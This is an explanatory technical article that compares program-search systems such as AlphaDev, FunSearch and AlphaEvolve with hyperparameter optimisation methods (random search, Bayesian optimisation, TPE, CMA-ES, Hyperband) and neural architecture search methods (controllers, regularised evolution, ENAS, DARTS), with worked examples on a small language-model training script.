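# Searching over programs and searching over fixed spaces: AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve compared with hyperparameter optimisation and neural architecture search

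## The parts of an automated design search

An automated design search is a computer program that looks for a good design by trying one, recording how well it works, and using the records so far to pick the next. Machine-learning researchers have long run two kinds of search. Hyperparameter optimisation picks the settings of a training run, and neural architecture search picks the layout of a neural network. In both, people write down the options before the search begins. In program search, each design is an executable program.

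Three systems from Google DeepMind made program search widely known. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) presents AlphaDev, which builds short sorting programs one processor instruction at a time. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short function and an automatic test scores each version. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) introduces a system of the same name that applies this idea to whole files of code. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has since announced that the company's cloud customers can use AlphaEvolve.

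To work out what a search gains and loses when its candidates are programs, we need a description that fits both the older searches and the newer ones.

### The common form

Call anything that a search can try a candidate, and write $x$ for it. The search space $X$ is the set of all candidates that the search could ever propose. An automatic procedure, the evaluator, runs a candidate and returns a score $f(x)$. Each evaluation has a cost $c(x)$, and the search as a whole has a budget $B$. The task is then

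$$\max_{x \in X} f(x), \quad \text{using trials } x_1, \dots, x_n \text{ with } c(x_1) + \dots + c(x_n) \le B.$$

The search returns the best of the $n$ candidates it tried. That need not be the best in $X$, and usually nobody knows how far off it is. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) note in the monograph *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that in practice people want reasonably good settings as fast as possible, which can still mean days of computation.

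Each field uses its own notation for the problem. Franceschi and colleagues write $\lambda$ for a list of settings and minimise an error, which is the same as maximising its negative. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Neural Architecture Search*, seek the architecture $a$ in a space $\mathcal{A}$ with the highest accuracy that a search can reach within a time or computing budget $t$. For systems like AlphaEvolve, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the goal as finding a program $p$ in a space of programs $\mathcal{P}$ that maximises a score $V(p)$.

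The formula leaves out the proposer, which picks the next candidate. A search consists of a space, a proposer, an evaluator and a budget. An earlier survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), divides the subject into search space, search strategy and performance estimation, with no separate heading for the budget. The budget deserves its own heading because it can change which of two proposers performs better. A method that needs many trials before it learns anything may do worse than another after ten trials but better after three hundred.

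### A script that trains a small language model

A single example can illustrate all of this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a repository, autoresearch, whose central file trains a small language model for five minutes on one graphics processor. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a test bed, and the ranges and run times below come from that set-up.

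A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which this one has about 50 million. Training sets them. The script feeds the network a batch of text, computes a loss $L$ that measures how badly the network predicted it, and shifts all the parameters $w$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

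$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The batch size is the amount of text used to compute each step. (Karpathy's script uses a more elaborate update rule, but it has the same two settings.) The network barely improves in the five minutes if the learning rate is too small, but a rate that is too large makes the steps overshoot and can increase the loss. A bigger batch gives a more reliable estimate of the slope but leaves time for fewer steps.

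Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size, that someone has to choose before training because training does not learn them. A network's architecture is its arrangement of layers and operations, for instance how many layers it has and what each one computes.

Training cannot set the hyperparameters as well, and Franceschi and colleagues explain why with a simple text classifier. One of its hyperparameters is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. A weaker penalty means a lower training loss, so if training could set the strength, it would always end at the lowest value available, whatever the data, and the penalty would do nothing.

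So the score has to come from other data. Validation means measuring the trained network on text that it did not train on. For the script, the measure is validation bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of bytes in the validation text. Lower is better, so $f(x)$ in the common form is this number with a minus sign in front. An ordinary file spends eight bits on each byte. The unmodified script reaches about 0.991, which means that its model could in principle compress the text to roughly an eighth of its size. Because $N$ counts bytes, the measure also stays comparable when a candidate cuts the text into different pieces.

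A search that scores hundreds of candidates on the same validation text will favour some that scored well by luck. Franceschi and colleagues therefore require a further test set to get an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality. Held-out data in this sense is data that the search never used.

### Three searches on the same script

Ferreira and colleagues let one of the script's learning rates vary between 0.005 and 0.2, and the batch size between 65,536 and 2,097,152 tokens, the pieces into which the script cuts its text. In a search over these two settings alone, a candidate is a pair of numbers, such as Karpathy's own choice of 0.04 and 524,288. Ten values for each setting give 100 pairs, and trying them all in five-minute runs takes a little over eight hours. The full list has 14 settings, and ten values for each would give $10^{14}$ combinations, which would take close to a billion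 years to try. This is why so much research has gone into the proposer.

A search can also choose the network's layers from a fixed set of options. In the same set-up, the network has 4 to 24 layers and one of six patterns of attention, the operation through which a layer draws on earlier text. Some layers use only nearby text and others use the whole passage, and the pattern fixes the order in which the two kinds alternate. This gives 21 × 6 = 126 architectures. If the search could choose between the two kinds separately for each layer, a 24-layer network alone would have $2^{24}$ versions, nearly 17 million.

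Depth and attention pattern are in the same list of 14 as the learning rates, and hyperparameter optimisation and architecture search are hard to separate. White and colleagues note that some researchers count architecture search as part of hyperparameter optimisation. They would also accept the name "hyperparameter tuning" for a search that doesn't change the connections between layers. Architecture search usually decides how the operations connect, which requires more specialised methods. Both fields search a fixed space, one whose dimensions and options people listed before the search began.

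The choice of search space can matter as much as the search method. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues on judging whether product reviews are positive. The search space included choices about how to turn text into features, which others had settled in advance. With these included, a plain linear classifier reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% and 92.22% for two neural networks. No proposer could have found that classifier if the space had left out the feature choices.

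The last way to search is to rewrite the script. A candidate is the whole text of the training file, and the proposer is a second, much more capable language model that receives the current script with its past scores and writes a change. The change may be a new learning rate, an extra layer, or an update rule that nobody had thought to list. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a script that trains an image classifier. A single proposal increases the network from three blocks of layers to six and replaces the update rule with a variant that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

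AlphaEvolve's users still limit the search by marking which sections of code it may change. In the image example, the function that computes the score is outside those sections. Within them, almost any edit is possible, including one that stops the script from running.

### How a proposer picks the next candidate

The simplest proposer is random search, which draws settings at random without using earlier results. It treats training as what *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, calls a black box, where only the input settings and the resulting validation loss are visible. Most other proposers use earlier results, for example by fitting a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings.

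Evolutionary search uses past results in a way that also works for programs. It keeps a population, which is a collection of candidates with their scores. Selection discards the weak candidates and makes some of the strong ones parents of the next round. Mutation makes a small random change to a parent. On the training script, this could mean running twenty settings, keeping the best five, multiplying each one's learning rate by a random factor near one, and running the new settings. Many versions add recombination, in which a new candidate takes, say, its learning rate from one parent and its batch size from another.

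Random changes work well on numbers, but a random change to a few characters of a program will nearly always break it. For a long time programmers therefore wrote special mutation rules by hand. A University of Virginia lecture presents FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as using a language model to make the mutations instead. The rest of the loop hardly changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likewise describes AlphaEvolve as a population of programs that improves through variation and selection, with the language model supplying the variation.

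### What an evaluation costs, and what a budget counts

An automated design search needs an evaluator that runs unattended. Romera-Paredes and colleagues restrict FunSearch to problems that are "easy to evaluate" though hard to solve, and Novikov and colleagues rule out tasks that need experiments by hand. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* that this approach has succeeded mostly on problems where scoring is fast and reliable, such as packing, routing and scheduling.

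The evaluator also needs a rule for candidates that fail. A large network with a large batch can exhaust the processor's memory. Ferreira and colleagues gave such runs a score of 100 bits per byte, about a hundred times worse than a normal result, to steer the proposers away from similar settings. FunSearch drops programs that exceed their time or memory limit or return invalid output. Scores can also vary slightly between runs with the same settings, so a tiny lead may be due to chance.

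The time needed to evaluate one candidate varies enormously. AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions. A news article, *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms*, gives the time for sorting four integers with an AlphaDev routine as 1.96 nanoseconds, so a processor could do about half a million such sorts in a millisecond. FunSearch's evaluations can take minutes. A learning algorithm may need hours or days to finish, and it has no score until then. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing on one AlphaEvolve candidate, spread over many machines. In a day, a single machine can complete 86 million evaluations that take a millisecond each, 288 that take five minutes, or one that takes all day. A proposer can waste many evaluations when each takes a millisecond, but it can hardly search at all when each takes a day.

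The usual remedy is proxy evaluation, which replaces the full test with one that needs less compute. Five minutes of training can stand in for a run of several weeks, though the learning rate that does best in five minutes may well do worse over the full run. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) addresses this problem for large language models, where trial and error at full scale takes too much compute. Its method trains an agent on experiments that need little compute to choose configurations for those that need a lot.

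The unit used to measure a search budget can favour one method over another. Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours of training time, excluding the time language models spent writing proposals. This is sensible for comparing the quality of proposals, but it understates the resources used by a method that relies on a large language model. In *OptiArena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models improve game-playing programs, each model gets five edits per task. The benchmark's logs list tokens, money, evaluator time and invalid candidates separately. The 540 final evaluations took 343.9 hours of evaluator time, or about 38 minutes each.

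## Hyperparameter optimisation: choosing values for a fixed list of settings

Hyperparameter optimisation starts from a written list of settings. It gives each setting a type (a whole number, a real number or a choice among named options), a lowest and a highest value, and often a scale. The learning rates on the 14-item list for Karpathy's script use a logarithmic scale, so the step from 0.01 to 0.02 is as long as the step from 0.1 to 0.2. Each candidate is a point in a 14-dimensional space. The methods differ in how they choose the next candidate and how long they train it.

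### Random search

Grid search, the traditional method, tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Many of those trials are redundant if only some of the settings matter. With two settings, a grid of nine trials tests three values of each, while nine random draws test nine. If the score depends almost entirely on the learning rate, random search therefore tests three times as many learning rates in the same number of trials. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio made this case in 2012, and random search has since become the usual baseline.

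Suppose that good candidates take up a share $p$ of the space. Each draw misses them with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one of $K$ draws hits is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K .$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $K = 60$, this is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The formula makes random search look better than it is because it leaves out the number of settings. The best 5% of a large space may still be mediocre, and the share of really good candidates usually shrinks as more settings matter. Franceschi and colleagues consider a case where a good candidate must have each important setting in a particular half of its range. With three important settings, $p$ is one eighth, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of finding a good candidate. With ten, more than 3,000 draws are needed for the same chance.

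Random draws also bunch together. With four draws over two settings, the chance that every quarter of the space gets one is only 3 in 32. Quasi-random sequences spread the points more evenly, and they consistently beat random search on deep-learning tasks in a 2017 comparison by Bousquet and colleagues.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the scores of earlier trials to choose the next one. It starts with a few random trials and fits a surrogate model to their scores. The surrogate is a statistical model that predicts the score and takes far less time to run than training. A formula called the acquisition function then rates untried combinations of values by how useful a trial of each would be. The search trains a model with the highest-rated combination, refits the surrogate with the new score included, and repeats.

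The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar candidates have similar scores, and for each candidate $x$ it gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that expresses the uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near points that the search has tried and large far away from them. Let the score be validation bits per byte, and let $\beta$ be the lowest value so far. A common acquisition function is the expected improvement:

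$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\beta - y(x),\, 0)\big] = (\beta - \mu)\,\Phi(\nu) + \sigma\,\varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $y(x)$ is the uncertain score, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the best score so far is 0.980, where lower is better. The surrogate predicts 0.979 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and 0.985 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 0.010. A's predicted score is better than the current best and B's is worse, but B's expected improvement is about 0.0020 and A's is about 0.0011, so the search tries B. A will probably bring a tiny gain, but B has a fair chance of a large one. Expected improvement therefore balances exploitation (refining what already works) against exploration (trying parts of the space where little is known).

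One early success was with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Using Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings of its move search raised its win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%, according to Franceschi and colleagues.

The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, so it becomes impractical after a few thousand. This hardly matters when each trial takes five minutes. A more common problem is that Gaussian processes work well with smooth numeric settings but poorly with named options. SMAC, another widely used method, replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees.

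### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, turns the modelling around. A Gaussian process predicts the score from the settings, whereas TPE models which settings tend to go with good scores. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, sets out the steps. The method sorts the trials by score and splits them into a better group and a worse group. With 100 trials and a cut at 15%, the better group has 15 members. It then places a small bell curve on each member and adds the curves up, which gives a density $l(x)$ for the better group and $g(x)$ for the worse one. Finally it draws a batch of new candidates from $l$ and trains the one with the highest ratio

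$$r(x) = \frac{l(x)}{g(x)} .$$

The denominator corrects for how often the search has tried each value. If the search has tried one batch size often, many good trials may share it, but many bad trials will too, so the ratio stays near one.

Watanabe notes that ranking candidates by this ratio amounts to ranking them by their probability of beating the cut, regardless of the size of the gain. If the cut were at 0.980, candidate A above would have an 84% chance of beating it and B only 31%, so this rule prefers A. TPE therefore tends to search close to what has already worked, and moving the cut changes how closely. In Watanabe's test on a standard function, TPE found the best region after about 500 evaluations when the better group was a fixed share of the trials, and after about 100 when the share shrank as trials accumulated. An optimiser therefore has its own hyperparameters, which also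 have to be chosen.

*BORE* (2021) points out that TPE's computation grows only in proportion to the number of trials. TPE also accepts a mix of numbers and named options, and the popular software packages Hyperopt and Optuna include it.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, dates from 1996. It is an evolutionary method, but its state is a single bell-shaped cloud from which it draws each new generation:

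$$x = m + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C).$$

The mean $m$ is a complete list of settings at the centre of the cloud. The step size $\sigma$ sets how far the draws spread. The covariance matrix $C$ sets the cloud's shape, which can be long in one direction and narrow in another.

After each generation the method ranks the draws, typically keeps the better half, and moves $m$ to their weighted average, with more weight on the best. It re-estimates $C$ from the same draws and adjusts $\sigma$. If the good runs combined high learning rates with large batches and low rates with small ones, the distribution stretches in that direction, and the next generation changes the two settings together. With 13 numeric settings, $C$ holds 13 variances and 78 covariances, which is a lot to estimate from a few dozen runs, so implementations average the estimates over several generations.

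The outcome can depend heavily on luck. Ferreira and colleagues ran CMA-ES three times on Karpathy's script. From a starting point of about 0.991 bits per byte, the best run got down to 0.9741 and the worst to 0.9829.

### Stopping poor runs early

All of these methods, as described so far, train every candidate to the end. Successive halving saves time by dropping the weak ones early. An epoch is one pass over the training data. Start with 81 random candidates and train each for one epoch. Keep the best 27 and train them for 3 epochs, then the best 9 for 9 epochs, the best 3 for 27, and the last one for 81. (The name comes from a version that keeps half each time. This one keeps a third.)

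Each of the five rungs uses 81 epochs, for a total of 405. Training all 81 candidates in full would take 6,561 epochs, about sixteen times as many. If the search resumes saved runs instead of restarting candidates from scratch on every rung, the total falls from 405 to 297.

The saving depends on early rankings resembling final ones. If they don't, it is better to train fewer candidates for longer, but nobody knows beforehand which case applies. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) proposed running several versions in turn. In its example, the first version starts 81 candidates at 1 epoch, the next three start 27 at 3, 9 at 9 and 6 at 27, and the last trains 5 candidates for all 81 epochs. According to the paper's table, the whole schedule tries 128 candidates using as much training as 21 full runs.

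Li and colleagues compared Hyperband with three Bayesian methods and with random search given twice the budget, using three image datasets. Only Hyperband and a version of SMAC with early stopping beat random search on all three, so on these tasks deciding how long to train each configuration mattered at least as much as deciding which ones to train. SMAC with early stopping beat Hyperband on the dataset of house numbers, which suggested combining the two approaches.

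*DEHB* (2021) notes that Hyperband can fall behind on long searches because it still draws its candidates at random. BOHB replaces the random draws with TPE models fitted at each training length. *mlr3mbo* (2026) calls methods of this type a de facto standard. ASHA, another variant, suits large clusters. It promotes a candidate as soon as it ranks high enough among those finished so far, so no machine has to wait for the slowest run on a rung.

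*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how far an early ranking can be trusted in a current language model. It examines direct preference optimisation, a late training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The candidates varied in learning rate and in $\beta$ (unrelated to the best score above), which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst candidates differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, while the gain from the whole stage was 176 points. The worst candidates left the model worse than it was before the stage.

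At about 30% of training, the correlation between current and final rankings was 0.85 for the smallest model and 0.63 for the largest (1 would mean an identical order). These correlations are high enough to justify discarding clearly poor settings at that point, but they give much less support to a first rung of one epoch out of 81, which is about 1% of a run.

Mahadik and colleagues also compared search methods, using models fitted to their logged runs instead of new training runs. With a budget of about two full runs, no method did detectably better than random search, because the budget usually ran out before the adaptive part began. A team limited to a few runs therefore has little reason to use anything more elaborate. With eight times that budget, CQR, which predicts a range of likely scores for each candidate, beat random search most consistently. TPE, ASHA and BOHB also beat it, though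 not under every fitted model.

### What the list makes possible

Every candidate has the same 14 entries, so a search can measure how far apart two candidates are. Gaussian processes, TPE and CMA-ES all depend on this. People can also use these distances to study how a search behaves. Ferreira and colleagues scaled each numeric setting to run from 0 to 1 and found that the average distance between one trial and the next was 0.41 for TPE, 0.58 for CMA-ES and 1.38 for random search. They give no such figure for the language-model agent that edited the script directly.

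When there are distances between candidates, a crash is evidence against every candidate nearby. In the same experiment, 56% of random search's trials ran out of memory, against 36% for SMAC, 16% for CMA-ES and 11% for TPE. Random search improved only about a quarter as much as TPE, averaging 0.9873 bits per byte to TPE's 0.9768. Avoiding memory failures, which Ferreira and colleagues stress, can't fully explain this gap. Failed runs end within 30 seconds, so random search had time for far more trials, and going by the reported averages, it completed about 250 successful runs to TPE's 280. Most of TPE's lead must come from choosing better settings for its successful runs.

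Choosing the next candidate also takes almost no compute, because it is a small calculation on a few hundred rows of numbers. Li and colleagues put Hyperband's total overhead, including the time to set up and validate models, below 5%.

### What the list rules out

Hyperparameter optimisation cannot propose a change that is not on its list of settings. Ferreira and colleagues tried to keep human judgement out of the selection by using a program to collect every top-level variable in the script that had a name in capitals and a plain number or text as its value. The search therefore could not change a constant inside a function or introduce a new update rule. People still had to set the ranges by hand.

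A search range that is too narrow can exclude the best value, and the only sign may be that the best value found is at the edge of the range. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best overall value of $\beta$ on their main dataset was 0.01 for all five model sizes, but 0.01 was also the lowest value they had tried. They treat it only as the best value within the grid and advise extending the range in such cases.

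Very wide ranges can also hurt a search by making good candidates rarer. Suppose good candidates fill 5% of a space, and someone doubles the ranges of two settings without adding any good candidates. The share falls to 1.25%, and the chance that 60 random draws include a good candidate drops from 95% to 53%.

### Settings that exist only under some choices

Some settings apply only when another setting takes a certain value. Watanabe's example is a network with two or three layers, where the third layer has its own dropout rate (the fraction of units switched off at random during training). A two-layer network doesn't have that setting. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) describes a larger case, in which the first setting determines whether the model is a neural network or a decision-tree model. The number of layers applies only to the neural network, and the minimum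 gain for splitting a branch applies only to the decision-tree model.

Such conditional settings make it hard to measure the distance between two configurations, since a neural network and a tree model share few settings. TPE and SMAC can handle conditional settings, which are what "tree-structured" refers to in TPE's name. Li and colleagues left Spearmint, a Gaussian-process method, out of their tests with conditional settings because it did not support them. One of those tests used a space with 15 classifiers, 18 ways of preparing the data and 110 hyperparameters in total. This space was still fixed, because people wrote down every branch.

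Conditional settings also make it harder to tell which settings mattered. By default, Optuna's importance tool leaves out any setting that does not appear in every trial. Baba and colleagues show that a simple extension wrongly credits a conditional setting with the effect of the choice that switched it on, so even an inactive setting can look important. Their correction compares only trials in which the same branch was active.

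### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Repeated full training runs cost too much for the largest language models, so developers usually rely on hyperparameter transfer. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes this as finding the best settings at small scale, together with a rule for extrapolating them to larger scales.

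The best-known rule is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. Each unit in a wider network adds up more inputs, so the same learning rate changes its output more. μP rescales the learning rates and the initial weights to keep those changes about the same size at any width. In the version that *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tests, the learning rate of the main weight matrices is inversely proportional to the width, so a rate of 0.0028 at width 128 becomes 0.00035 at width 1,024. The scaling factor depends on the update rule. For a variant of Muon, a newer update rule, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) divides the learning rate by the square root of the width ratio.

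*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the original demonstration, in which researchers tuned settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The review also warns that batch size, training length and architecture may not transfer.

Transferring a learning rate to a deeper network is a known difficulty. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. A correction for depth kept it between 0.014 and 0.016. The best loss at each depth was about the same with or without the correction, so the correction saves tuning but does not improve the model. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* reports that a learning rate chosen on a 12-layer network with the width rule alone was apparently too large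 for a much deeper one, though the training data had also changed.

Longer training calls for a lower rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long needs half the peak learning rate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, arrived at nearly the same figure by a different route. They trained four models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at a range of learning rates and fitted a formula to the best ones:

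$$\eta^* \propto N^{-0.22} \, D^{-0.35},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training data. Eight times the data multiplies the rate by 0.48.

Zhou and colleagues then tested their formula against an extended version of μP on models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted formula gave better results on two broad knowledge tests at both sizes. This is evidence against treating μP as the default at scale, although it comes from only two target models. A single learning rate may still not suit every size. *Chimera* (2026) applied the rate tuned on a small image-generating model to larger models in the same family, and several became unstable. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) combines the approaches, using μP for width and a fitted rule for the amount of data, and chooses the batch size that makes best use of the hardware.

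In preference training, transfer between model sizes can fail completely. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best candidate for a 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine they compared on the 4-billion model from the same family. They were able to identify the best candidate for the larger model by training the candidates on it directly and stopping at 30% of training.

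## Neural architecture search: choosing a network from a fixed set of designs

Neural architecture search usually has to choose a network's wiring as well as its operations. The number of possible wirings grows very fast with depth, so most researchers search for one or two small blocks, called cells, and build the whole network by stacking copies of them.

### Cells and how to count them

A cell is a small graph without loops. Each node holds a feature map, the grid of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and each arrow between nodes applies an operation from a fixed list. For image classifiers, the list usually includes convolution (sliding a small filter over the image), pooling (replacing each small patch with its average or maximum) and the skip connection, which copies its input unchanged. Many search spaces have a normal cell, which keeps the image resolution, and a reduction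 cell, which lowers it. People choose everything outside the cells, including how many copies to stack.

The most commonly used space of this kind comes from Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*. Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and adds four nodes of its own. Each new node takes input from two earlier nodes and applies one of seven operations to each input. The $k$-th new node has $k+1$ earlier nodes to choose from, so the number of possible cells is

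$$\prod_{k=1}^{4} \binom{k+1}{2} \cdot 7^2 = (1 \cdot 3 \cdot 6 \cdot 10) \cdot 49^4 \approx 10^9 .$$

A network needs a normal cell and a reduction cell, so there are about $10^{18}$ possible pairs, counting some equivalent graphs as different. Trying them all at one pair per second would take more than 30 billion years.

In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) defined a search space small enough that they could train every candidate. Their cell has four nodes and an arrow between every two of them, six in all. Each arrow gets one of five operations, one of which deletes the arrow, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. They trained all of these on three image datasets and published the results as a table, known as a tabular benchmark. A search method can look up a score instead of training a network, so researchers can repeat a search hundreds of times in minutes.

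Searching for cells makes the search space much smaller. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) counted $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ possible networks when each of 12 layers had its own operation and connections, but only $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ when they searched for two cells. White and colleagues say that cells found on a small dataset also tend to work on a large one if the network gets more copies of the cells and more filters, but that using cells makes it hard to find very unusual architectures.

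### Controllers and evolution

The current line of research began with Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They did not use cells for images. A small network, the controller, wrote out a description of a whole image classifier, one choice at a time: a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width from the same list, a number of filters, and so on for each layer. The search trained that classifier for 50 epochs and turned its validation accuracy into a reward $R$. It then adjusted the controller's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

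$$(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a),$$

where $a$ is the list of choices and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The update makes choices more likely if they led to a better network than usual, and less likely if they led to a worse one.

The test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The search trained 12,800 networks, up to 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). The best network it designed had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then widened every layer by 40 filters, which lowered the error to 3.65%, slightly below the 3.74% of a comparable hand-designed network. They had also decided where the pooling layers would go, so both they and the controller contributed to the final result.

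*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with an evolutionary method that keeps a population of 100 trained networks. At each step, the method draws 25 networks at random, copies the most accurate one and usually makes one small change to the copy, by moving an arrow or swapping an operation. It then trains the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest network.

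Evolutionary methods more often remove the worst member of the population than the oldest. But a network's accuracy depends partly on luck, so if only the worst are removed, a lucky network could stay for the whole search and have many descendants. Removing the oldest member means that a design lasts only if its copies also train well. Real and colleagues tested this explanation on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise, and removing the oldest worked better.

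They also ran evolution, a reinforcement-learning controller and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks per run. Evolution improved fastest at first and ended with about the same accuracy as the controller, but its networks needed less computation. Both beat random search. Each run used 450 GPUs for about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days.

### Sharing weights between candidates

Nearly all of that computing time went into training networks whose weights the search then discarded. ENAS, a method developed by Pham and colleagues, keeps the weights. It builds one large network that contains every candidate, with a separate set of weights for each operation in each position. Each candidate uses only some of the network's connections and the weights stored there. ENAS alternates between two stages. First it goes through the training data once, sampling a candidate for each batch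 and updating that candidate's weights. Then it keeps the weights fixed and trains the controller, using each candidate's accuracy on a batch of validation images as the reward. At the end it trains the chosen design from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, and Pham and colleagues report that the method reduced GPU time more than a thousandfold.

DARTS, the search method that Liu and colleagues introduced with their space, also shares weights but has no controller. During the search, every arrow applies all the operations at once and mixes their outputs:

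$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\; o(x).$$

With three operations and $\alpha$ values of 1, 0 and 0, the mix is 58%, 21% and 21%. The choice of an operation has become a set of adjustable numbers, so gradient descent can improve it in the same way as it improves the network's weights $w$. The aim is

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\big), \qquad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha).$$

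Finding $w^*$ exactly would require training the network to convergence after every change to $\alpha$. DARTS approximates it with a single training step, and alternates between updating $\alpha$ on validation data and $w$ on training data. When the search ends, each node keeps its two strongest inputs, each with its strongest operation, and the other inputs and operations are removed.

The split between training and validation data matters for the same reason as in hyperparameter optimisation. When Liu and colleagues fitted both $\alpha$ and $w$ on all the data, in two versions of this experiment, the resulting cells had error rates of 3.56% and 4.16%, both higher than the 3.29% of the best of 24 random cells.

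They also collected results for the main methods on CIFAR-10:

| Search | Proposer | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | controller | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | regularised evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | controller with shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | gradient descent with shared weights | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search | 24 random cells | 4 | 3.29% |

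The GPU times are not quite comparable, because the figure for DARTS covers four searches and the figure for ENAS covers only one. Choosing the best of the four DARTS cells also took another GPU-day. Even so, sharing weights cut GPU time by a factor of several hundred or more, while the error rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

### How shared weights can misrank candidates

Weight sharing picks the right design only if candidates rank in roughly the same order with shared weights as they would after separate training, which is not guaranteed. The weights in each position are a compromise between all the candidates that use them, and *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that this keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance during the search.

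DARTS did badly when Dong and Yang ran it on the space covered by their table of 15,625 cells. All three runs ended with a skip connection on every arrow, which makes a cell that has no weights to train and only passes on a scaled copy of its input. That cell reached 54.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.37% for the best cell in the table and an average of 93.70% for random search. Dong and Yang suggest that the failure may come from the settings of DARTS, which Liu and colleagues had chosen for a different space. If so, people still need to tune DARTS for each new space, although it was meant to spare them the work of design.

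Later versions of DARTS fixed the problem on this benchmark. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them, DrNAS and β-DARTS, at 94.36%, almost the best possible score. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone can look up the best cell and adjust a method until it finds that cell. Dong and Yang had warned against this and asked users not to favour particular operations.

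### Random search with a fair budget

The random search in Liu and colleagues' comparison trained only 24 cells. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search the same efficiency techniques and about the same computing time as the methods it was compared with. They searched the DARTS space and trained each final network ten times from different random starting points.

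Their first version used ASHA, the form of successive halving that does not wait for slow runs. It tried more than 700 cells in 9 GPU-days, and the best had an average error of 3.03%. Their second version trained a large shared network on randomly drawn candidates, then used it to rank thousands of random cells. This took 9.7 GPU-days, and the best cell had an error of 2.85%. When they reran DARTS with 10 GPU-days, it reached 2.78%. So most of the earlier gap between DARTS and random search came from the weak baseline.

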